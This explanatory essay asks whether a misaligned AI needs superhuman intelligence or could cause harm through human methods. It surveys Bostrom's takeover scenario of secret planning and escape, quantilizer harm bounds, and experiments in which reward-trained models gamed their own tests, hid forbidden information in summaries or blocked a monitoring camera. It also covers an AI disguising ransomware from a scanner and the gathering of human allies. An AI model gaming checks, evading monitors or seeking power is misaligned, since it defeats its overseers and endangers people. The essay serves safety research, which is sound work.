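# Does a misaligned AI have to be smarter than humans to be dangerous, or are human methods enough?

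## What the question compares

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers mostly shape an AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they rate highly during training, and the AI can learn a goal that only resembles the one they had in mind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an example from a boat-racing game. Developers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

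People disagree about how likely a powerful AI is to end up with dangerous goals, and about what else a misaligned AI would need in order to do grave harm. Some think it would have to be much more intelligent than people. Others think ordinary human methods, such as persuading, paying, threatening, deceiving, hacking and organising, would be enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that greater ability matters in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his takeover scenario in four stages. Researchers build an AI that increasingly helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main source of its own improvement, and its ability rises explosively. It makes a long-term plan in secret, behaves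 well in the meantime, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition. Such an AI could think faster than its opponents, know more, run more copies of itself, and invent new weapons or means of influence. Defences that people built against other people might well fail against it.

The rival argument starts from what people have already done with human abilities. Swindlers have ruined banks and small parties have seized states using talk, money and organisation. An AI that did these things about as well as people do could be dangerous too, given the opportunity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky recounts Bostrom's case and then argues that the danger does not depend on it, since AIs with roughly human skills could come to outnumber people. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual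 highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with merely human intelligence.

Both arguments assume that the AIs have misaligned goals. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then to consider what would happen. In this context, an AI wants something if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for getting it. Carlsmith calls this agentic planning, and the definition doesn't require feelings.

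### Ability and methods

An AI can be smarter than humans and still use human methods. Its ability is how well, how fast or how widely it does things, and its methods are the things it does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same legal moves as every human player and chose among them better. Anyone who could have predicted its moves exactly could have played at least as well as it did, according to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry on why some agents are hard to predict. The entry also describes the reverse, an AI that is less competent overall than a person but may hit on strategies nobody expected because it searches among options people handle badly.

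Suppose a company uses an AI to answer its mail and keep its books, and the AI wants money and allies. With money, it could buy computing power and services. Allies could do things the AI can't do without a body or legal standing, such as signing a lease on a data center. The actions it might take fall into three broad cases.

| Case | Getting money | Getting allies |
|---|---|---|
| Human methods at human ability | Takes on paid remote work, or diverts payments as a crooked bookkeeper would | Wins people over one at a time with pay, promises or threats |
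| Human methods with superhuman speed, breadth or numbers | Does the same work, or the same fraud, in thousands of places at once | Holds thousands of conversations at once, each drawing on expert knowledge of the person's trade and troubles |
| New methods | Sells a technology that no human has devised | Influences people through some feature of human psychology that no scientist has discovered |

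Some of the dispute over "human-level" AI comes from people placing the same system in different rows. The AIs in the Cold Takes essay belong in the middle row because Karnofsky imagines enormous numbers of them, though they can sound like the top row because each can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do. People also use the term in different ways. Carlsmith finds it applied to a system that is in some general way as intelligent as a human, to a system that can do anything a given human can do (an average one, or the best one), and to a level of automation at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than workers. Machines of the last kind would be well beyond human level in the ordinary sense. The useful definition for comparing ability with methods is a narrow one, in which a human-level AI can do roughly what a skilled person at a computer can do, and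 no more per task.

Carlsmith's analysis covers any AI that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. An AI can meet that standard without being superintelligent or matching humans at everything, and Carlsmith admits that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. Carlsmith has yet to hear of a level of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that there is one. Sotala adds a reason for doubt, which is that the skill at biological warfare an attacker needs depends on how good the world's defences against it are, so the dangerous level changes as the defences do.

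### What "smarter" can mean

*Superintelligence 5*, another guide in the same series, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves as it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

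For an AI that wants money and allies, it helps to separate four advantages: speed, copies, breadth and quality.

Speed is how much thinking, writing or acting an AI gets done per hour compared with a person. The argument that AI could be very fast rests on hardware. Carlsmith recounts from Bostrom's book that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a processor's clock can reach about two billion ticks a second, around ten million times faster. But this compares components, and an AI wouldn't necessarily get ten million times as much done. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he says the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit it. The bookkeeping AI, for example, could write to an investor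 in seconds and still wait a week for the reply.

Copies are instances of the same AI running at the same time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that people can copy a computer's program and memory perfectly, so each new instance starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a human organisation has to recruit and train people. Copies help most when the work can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Similarly, a thousand copies could court a thousand possible allies, but they could not make one wary person trust them a thousand times faster. A large number of copies is also not automatically a collective superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in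 the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's standard that the system as a whole must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general domains.

Bostrom does not list breadth, the number of fields one system knows at once, as a separate form of superintelligence. A team of specialists can have breadth, but its members need time to explain things to one another. A single AI that knows tax law, accounting software and the habits of auditors might notice a gap between them that no member of the team was in a position to see.

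Quality of intelligence is the ability to find better plans or ideas than a person would find even with unlimited time. It is the hardest of the four to measure because, according to the guide, "ten times" the quality has no obvious meaning. It also doesn't fit in a single row of the table, because better judgement may lead to new methods or, as with Deep Blue, to better use of familiar ones.

Bostrom holds that his three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is immediately good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could in time produce the others. For example, a large population of human-level AIs might do the research that leads to an AI of higher quality. If he is right, the differences between the forms matter most for what an AI can do early on, before it has had time to turn one advantage into another.

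Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. In the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, they are:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
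- technology research, for military force, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

People already do most of this, though not well enough to take over the world. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI could be more persuasive than any human who has ever lived and still fall short. Many levels of ability lie between a skilled person's and a superpower, and an AI at one of those levels might or might not be dangerous. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, disputes that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

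### What "copying human methods" can mean

The phrase "copies human methods" is no clearer than "smarter". It can mean that the AI is an imitator, which developers trained to do what a person would do in the same situation, as when a language model learns to predict human writing. This doesn't specify how fast the AI runs or how many copies there are, so an imitator of an ordinary bookkeeper could run in ten thousand copies.

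The phrase can instead mean that the AI uses only plans that people can understand. This meaning depends on whether people would have to invent the plan themselves or only recognise it as a good one. The entry *strong uncontainability* offers a test based on the history of cooling houses. Somebody from the 10th century could understand the problem and suggest building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room. But they would not expect an air conditioner to work, even if they saw its exact blueprint, because it depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody knew then. A method can therefore be new in a weak sense, where no human has devised it but an expert would see the point at once, or in a strong sense, where the expert would need more facts about the world before believing it would work.

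A patient accountant could follow a fraud that ran through forty shell companies, even if it were more elaborate than any a human has committed. But if the AI composed an odd sequence of sounds that made listeners generous, a psychologist who read the plan beforehand would expect it to have no effect. Some subjects leave more room than others for plans of the strong kind. The entry argues for expecting them in human psychology because the subject is complicated and poorly understood, and past discoveries about it were often surprising. They seem much less likely in ordinary chemistry, where even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. A plan might also be hard to follow because the AI thinks in unfamiliar abstractions, even if the plan doesn't depend on undiscovered facts. *From AGI to ASI* relays an argument that a machine with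 very fast input and output may not need the coarse abstractions people think with, and may form quite different ones.

Lastly, the phrase can mean that the AI has only human-level skill, the case in the top row of the table. Someone who says that an AI "only copies people" may mean how it was trained while the listener hears a claim about its skill, and evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for the other.

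### Three levels of harm

The answer may also depend on how much harm is meant. *Serious damage* is very large-scale harm that still leaves people in control of what happens next. Writers set different thresholds for harm on this scale. Carlsmith treats more than a trillion dollars of damage as a mark of high-impact misbehaviour, while Sotala defines a catastrophe as serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

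*Takeover* means that AI systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot take back. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of loss that a takeover could bring. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation destroys people's capacity to build good lives for themselves, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or company. Disenfranchisement ends humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and could happen even if daily life stayed comfortable.

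Bales also explains why an AI does not take over merely by getting rich. Money gives it "power-to", the capacity to get things done, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it, as when a researcher makes a fortune from a cure for cancer. "Power-over" is the ability to make others act as they otherwise wouldn't, so someone is always subject to it. The AI in the running example gets power-to from its money and perhaps power-over from its influence over its allies, although Bales notes that on some views paying people for their work need not count as domination.

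A weak AI could not gain this kind of control over people, and a sufficiently strong one might not seek it, since it would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Bales calls the range of ability in between a "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. Above that range, people might still be in danger, because an AI with vast ambitions could take the resources they live on.

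*Extinction* means that no humans are left. Takeover and extinction can each happen without the other, since AI systems could rule over living people, and an attack could kill everyone and destroy the AI as well. Bales argues that a takeover would probably make extinction more likely, because many decisions would no longer rest with people who care whether humanity survives. When Karnofsky writes in the Cold Takes essay that AIs could "defeat" humanity, he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his conclusion covers both takeover and extinction. A single disaster might be enough for serious damage, but to take over, an AI has to keep what it has seized while people try to get it back, and to cause extinction it has to reach everybody.

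### A fair comparison

Imagined contests between a superintelligence and a human-level AI often give the two very different resources. If the superintelligence has internet access, a fortune and a robot factory, while the human-level AI has only a chat window, the outcome depends mainly on those resources and not on intelligence. The nuclear example can mislead in the same way, because the danger there comes from authority over the weapons.

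Carlsmith treats an AI's objectives, capabilities and circumstances as separate things that designers might try to control. This division suggests that, to learn what greater ability or new methods add, we should vary only the ability or the methods and hold the AI's goals and access fixed. Access is the set of actions an AI is able and permitted to take with its tools, accounts, money and machines. If we compare the bookkeeping AI with a more capable one, both should have the same mailbox, permissions and bank balance.

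For a fair comparison, each AI must start with the same access. If the more capable one talks a manager into giving it a password, the password should count as a result of its ability. Changes in behaviour that result from greater ability should count too. Carlsmith observes that most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, yet would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Their goals are the same in both cases, and only the effort needed to get the money differs. Likewise, an AI that behaves honestly while fraud is difficult may turn to fraud once its skill makes fraud easy, even if its goals stay the same.

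This rule is hard to apply to copies, because the number an AI can run depends on its machines, which are part of its access. Amodei expects that a developer could run millions of instances of a powerful model on the computing resources used to train it. If one AI has those machines and the other has a single server, the first can run more copies regardless of how intelligent either of them is.

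## What an AI that copies people could do

One can reasonably argue that an AI that only imitates people would be safe. If the bookkeeping AI did only what a human bookkeeper might do, auditors would recognise any misconduct, and it would be about as rare as it is among human bookkeepers.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) contains a formal version of this argument. The AI in it learns from a demonstrator in a world that never resets, so a single early mistake could completely change what happens later. As a precaution, the AI underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator for more guidance. It asks less often as it learns. The main theorem limits how likely an event can be when the AI acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time.

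A misaligned AI has aims of its own, whereas a pure imitator has none beyond those of the people it copies. The argument therefore has to cover an AI that chooses among human actions.

### The quantilizer bound

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a design for such an AI, called the quantilizer. It starts with a set of actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the best fraction q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what people would do. If q is 1, it only imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero it comes to choose the single best action that any person might take. MIRI's announcement of the design, *New paper* (2015), calls it a compromise between a human and an AI that simply maximises.

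Quantilizers choose at random because the action that scores highest on a goal is often a strange one. In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor gives the example of a paperclip factory. The number of paperclips a factory makes is usually a fair guide to how useful it is to its owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number is probably bad for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected each one.

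The safety bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the human probability, so it has to scale up what it keeps by 1/q to make the total come to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for a person:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

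Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from a person

This derivation does not depend on the AI's goal, so the bound holds for a badly misaligned AI, even one that ranks the most harmful actions first.

Suppose each action a person takes in some job has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most a hundred times higher, or one in ten million. It reaches that limit if all the disastrous actions fall in the top 1% for its goal. If the AI takes 100 million actions a day, the limit allows up to ten expected disasters a day. A pure imitator working at the same pace would cause about one every ten days, and a person who took a thousand actions a day would cause about one every 2,700 years.

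The imitator in this example is no more reckless than the person it copies, but it does the work of 100,000 people and so causes as many disasters as 100,000 people would. Imitation limits the harm per action, but an AI that runs fast and in many copies takes more actions. Whether the total harm is tolerable therefore depends on how many actions the AI's machines and permissions allow.

Similar arithmetic is more reassuring about the worst harms, such as human extinction. If eight billion people each take a thousand actions a day, humanity takes eight trillion actions a day without going extinct. The chance that an ordinary human action leads to extinction must therefore be far below one in a billion. But this record comes from people in ordinary positions. Few people have controlled thousands of accounts at once or run a large data center without supervision, so there is much less evidence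 about how people would act in those positions.

The bound protects least against harms that people already cause fairly often. Suppose one bookkeeper in a thousand, given the AI's access, would set up a false supplier and pay it, and no other action a bookkeeper might take would bring in as much money. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks actions by how much money they bring in would set up the false supplier one time in ten.

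The factor of 1/q can also compound. If the AI quantilizes each step of a plan separately, a harmful three-step plan can become up to a million times as likely as it was for a person. Choosing among whole plans would keep the factor at a hundred, but the designers would then need to know how likely people are to carry out each plan. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It also considers the worry that an AI looking for a good-enough action might build a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer would avoid this if people rarely did it, but that is less reassuring in an office where people hand work to AI agents every day.

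*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a further difficulty when designers know only how well human actions turn out on average. Some of those actions may do great good that the AI's goal doesn't measure, and this may offset great harm from others. A quantilizer could drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Carey proves that if the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, pure imitation is the only strategy that guarantees any minimum outcome.

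Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games in which the AI's score didn't match what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, while the designer wanted it to stay upright and move along. An AI trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers by the designer's standard in all three games. One quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

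### Copies of people are imperfect

All of this assumes that the designers know how likely people are to take each action. In practice they would use a model trained on examples of human behaviour, and its predictions about the rarest actions are the hardest to check. To be 95% confident that disasters happen at most once in a billion actions, they would need to observe about three billion actions without a disaster. If the model instead gave disastrous actions a one-in-a-million chance, the bound in the worked example would rise from ten disasters a day to ten thousand.

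In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that errors of this kind are hard to avoid. An imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't be sure what a person would do, so a sensible one assigns some probability to actions that no person would take. If developers then train a second AI to earn rewards, and penalise it for straying too far from the imitator, the second AI can favour those actions because the imitator has not ruled them out.

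Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator. Whenever something happens that is simple to describe and has never happened before, the second AI can get close to the maximum reward while staying within a small distance of the imitator, however safely the human demonstrators behaved. More training data reduces the problem only very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the experience of self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets and still constantly meet unprecedented road conditions.

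The result matters for real systems because, according to Cohen and colleagues, developers trained the cutting-edge language models of 2024 with rewards while keeping them close to a purely predictive model. In an experiment with one such model, Mixtral, a reward-trained agent exploited the fact that the predictor still gave some probability to simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as bad, though not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, like the one in the 2021 theorem.

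### Does a copier stay at human level?

Carey suggests in *When to use quantilization* that projects which imitate human reasoning can basically only produce a speed superintelligence, one that thinks faster than humans but not better. Speed alone would still give an imitator considerable advantages. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes imitators that solve problems far larger than their expert could handle in practice. The expert is often a slow computer program, and the imitator is a compact network that answers in a fixed time.

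There is also evidence that imitation alone can produce better decisions than those of any of the people copied. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks learned only to predict the next character in a game's written record, without being told the rules or shown a board. Each network learned from players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. Zhang and colleagues then had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. They counted a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

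The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The one trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best of those players.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a network chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. Near zero, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten bad ones. A network at temperature 1 plays the best move 40% of the time, while one near zero almost always plays it, because each bad move gets only 6%. This works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a network that samples at temperature 1 can never beat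 the best player it learned from.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake. The third network may have failed to improve because players rated up to 1500 made less varied choices than weaker ones, which left less individual error for a vote to remove.

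A rating of 1500 is modest, slightly below that of Stockfish at the weakest setting tested. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be better than the people it copies. If most crooked bookkeepers spoil a fraud through careless slips, and the slips differ from one person to the next, an AI that made the most common choice at each step might succeed more often.

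Voting only works when people make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform the people it copies. In the first, each expert writes mostly about what they know, and the model learns to follow whoever knows the subject. In the second, the model combines knowledge from several experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone, such as whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, which takes both a cryptographer's knowledge and a lawyer's.

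The experiments on these effects used invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the model could not have learned them elsewhere. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs that mixed true and false facts, and a small language model, GPT-2, was trained on them. When each expert got only 20% of the facts right but their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. In the experiments on specialisation, where each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, the model could still reach high accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. An AI that only copies people could gain the advantage of breadth in this way.

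### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes a more general argument against a human ceiling on AI intelligence in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Developers first train GPTs, a kind of language model, to predict the next piece of text, and Yudkowsky argues that predicting what a person will write can take more intelligence than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. A person could write the list easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPTs to manage this for large primes, but the example shows that text a person wrote easily can still be hard to predict. Similarly, scientists get the results in a paper by running an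 experiment, while the model has to predict them. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. An actor who knew someone well enough to foresee their every mistake could play them perfectly without being equally prone to mistakes.

The example with prime numbers also shows a gap in the argument that imitating people is safe. A model that completed the list correctly would produce the same text a person did, but it would have done something no person can do. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with hashes, the scrambled strings that websites store in place of passwords. A web page might list each hash with the original text beside it. A model that could fill in the original text from the hash could recover passwords, even though the page was an ordinary human document.

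Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that training on text prediction keeps rewarding improvement past human level. One reviewer objects that his post moves from a claim about the training task to a claim about the trained model. A prediction task doesn't settle whether the resulting AI is best described as a predictor, an imitator or something else. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post argues that people use "GPT" for two different things, and that one of them is rightly called a simulator because it can generate text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions.

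Commenters disagree most sharply over Yudkowsky's statement that the GPTs' task is harder than being an actual human. Several think this step is invalid. They argue that being human is not a task with a fixed pass mark, since more intelligent people do better at most of what humans try to do. One reviewer thinks Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that being an actual human is not enough to solve the GPTs' task. Defenders say the weaker claim was always the point, because it is a reply to people who expect GPTs to stop at human level for lack of better training data.

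The weaker claim undermines the idea that copying people limits an AI to human ability, though it doesn't show that any particular model has exceeded that level. It is compatible with the quantilizer bound, which limits an AI's choice of actions rather than its abilities. An AI with superhuman abilities that chose actions with the same frequencies as people would cause disasters at the same rate per action as people do. The danger is that its training or circumstances could lead it to depart from those frequencies.

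### Training on results

Training on results can lead an AI away from human behaviour. As another reviewer of Yudkowsky's post points out, developers no longer train language models only to predict human text. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries things and developers reward it for how they turn out. If a person would make a certain move once in ten thousand games, an imitator learns to make it equally rarely. But if the move usually wins, reinforcement learning makes it more common each time the AI tries it, and nothing like the factor of 1/q limits the increase.

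DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by learning from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started from the rules of chess, shogi or Go, played itself, and learned from who won, so its training did not favour human-looking moves over better ones. Zhang and colleagues note that in chess it far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish.

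In Go, the designers want the AI to win, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Baffling actions are harder to judge in bookkeeping. If an AI's reward depends on reported profit, an incomprehensible series of transactions that raises the reward might be a clever saving or a fraud that the auditors missed.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that aims to keep an AI to plans its overseers understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, so an AI can learn to do something in March because it makes a reward easier to get in June. With MONA, the March action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. A bookkeeping AI trained this way would have no incentive to weaken the audit trail in March to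 gain a reward in June unless the overseer thought weakening it was a good idea.

They tested MONA in three settings, each of which offered the AI a way to cheat over several steps:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code would pass. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.
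- **Loan decisions.** A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it got about the best score possible without using nationality.
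- **Boxes and a camera.** A simple agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent that planned further ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

The approval has to come from a judgement made in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how the loan decision turned out, using a fixed copy of the model to make the decision, the hidden signals came back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that only lists the expected answers. It removes a reward for long-term cheating, but an AI could still cheat for other reasons.

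MONA's drawback is that the AI can't learn good plans that its overseers fail to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues think Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. But MONA allows more than imitation does. They prove that if the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained AI does at least as well as the expert and may do better. It can adopt a plan that people would not have invented, as long as they can see why it is good. In terms of the air-conditioner example, MONA allows methods that are new in the weak sense and removes the incentive to learn those that are new in the strong sense.

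Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind similarly weigh safety against performance. They reject making an AI pursue its goals less strongly in general, which is roughly what a quantilizer does, because they expect it to reduce performance significantly. They are more favourable to methods such as MONA that shorten only the planning horizon. A developer competing on performance might be reluctant to use even these methods, especially if the plans they forbid are often good ones.

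### Familiar methods and existing defences

If training does keep an AI to familiar methods, the people defending against it will already have experience with those methods. Banks already look for false suppliers, and companies have one person approve a payment and another make it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI trained to make a profit that discovers it can earn money by emailing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Its overseers might never have thought of this danger, but even a basic scan of outgoing code would probably catch it. However, if developers used the scanner's alarms as a training signal, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

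The main reply is that people built these defences for the amount of trouble that people cause. Suppose a bank stops 99% of false invoices. If criminals send ten, the bank will probably pay none of them. If an AI sends 100,000 of the same quality, the bank will pay about a thousand. Many defences also work by deterring people. A bookkeeper who steals risks prison and losing their career, and an accomplice may report the theft. An AI that runs many copies of itself could continue after some of them were caught, and it would need fewer human accomplices for the paperwork.

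Large numbers can help the defenders too. A hundred thousand invoices from the same AI are likely to share habits of wording or timing, and once an investigator has spotted one of these, software can search for it in all the other invoices. A bank that checks payments automatically can therefore improve its checks as the attempts increase, but one that relies on twenty investigators to read each suspicious invoice will fall behind, because it can't hire and train two thousand more in a week.

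## Taking power with ordinary means

*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives two examples of people who gained great power or wealth by ordinary means. Adolf Hitler used his skill as a speaker and his understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent. Satoshi Nakamoto, whose real identity is unknown, became a multibillionaire by posting the design for Bitcoin on an internet forum and keeping a store of the currency. Alexander calls them lower bounds on how dangerous a superintelligent persuader and a superintelligent programmer could be, since he sees no reason why a superintelligence would do worse than people far less skilled than it is.

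The argument needs four premises to show that human methods are enough:

1. People with human abilities have seized states or made vast fortunes through persuasion, money and organisation.
2. Their abilities were a large part of the reason they succeeded.
3. A misaligned AI could match those abilities.
4. The AI would get similar opportunities, even though it starts without a body or legal standing.

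The first premise is well documented. The third needs little argument in Alexander's case because he is writing about superintelligence, which by definition outperforms the best human persuaders. It is much harder to establish for a human-level AI. Billions of people lived through the 20th century and very few of them took over a country, so there is no reason to expect an AI that persuades about as well as a good salesperson to do what Hitler did.

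Nakamoto is also an awkward example, because nobody had made a currency like Bitcoin before. The method was new only in a weak sense, since experts could see the point once they had read the design. Bitcoin shows that somebody with human abilities can invent a new way to get rich. It is weaker evidence about an AI that uses only methods people already know, because an AI that launched another digital currency today would have thousands of competitors.

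### How much did Hitler's speeches matter?

In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) tested part of the second premise. Hitler made 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932. The speeches may seem to have caused this growth.

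But Hitler chose places selectively. He favoured populous areas, for example, and often went where his propaganda chief, Joseph Goebbels, was also speaking. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each area was to get a visit. They paired areas he visited with similar, unvisited areas that had been about as likely to get one, and compared how the vote changed in each from one election to the next. If the Nazi vote rose by fifteen points in both areas in a pair, the visit probably added nothing.

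Most of the effects Selb and Munzert estimated for Hitler's appearances were within one percentage point of zero. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The campaign lasted only six days, and Hitler flew around the country to speak at 21 events while the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, did not campaign. Hitler lost, but he received over two million more votes than in the first round, and Selb and Munzert think some of these came from his appearances.

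Their method measures what a visit added to everything else the party was doing, so it can't detect any effect Hitler had on the whole country at once, or on party members, donors and the politicians who made him chancellor in January 1933. Still, the finding makes the lower bound less straightforward. Hitler had a national party, a paramilitary force and an economic crisis to exploit, and an AI that matched his speeches but had none of these might achieve little.

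Controlling the media may have helped the Nazis more than eloquence did, and the same may be true of other propagandists. Selb and Munzert recount an earlier study of German radio, which found that before 1933, when broadcasts mostly favoured the government, the Nazis had less support in places with better reception. Soon after the party took over the radio, it had more support in those places.

### Conquest through allies

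Older conquests may be better evidence that a small group can defeat a much larger one. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out to capture ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and had carried out the plan by 1513. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with roughly a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. Most of the army he later led against it came from peoples who already had reasons to fight the Aztecs.

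One explanation is that the invaders combined somewhat better technology with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Critics reply that smallpox and other European diseases caused much of the invaders' success. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, since it didn't help the Portuguese in Asia that way, but superior ships might explain much of it. In Mexico the Spanish also had horses, steel armour and guns.

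These weapons were ordinary in Spain but new to the Aztecs, who had no practice in fighting them. An AI limited to methods its opponents already use couldn't surprise them in the same way. It could more easily copy Cortés's diplomacy. He only needed to find groups with a grievance and give them a better chance of acting on it, not persuade everybody in Mexico to follow him. An AI could likewise advise one human faction against another and gradually become indispensable to the winners.

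### Backing human candidates

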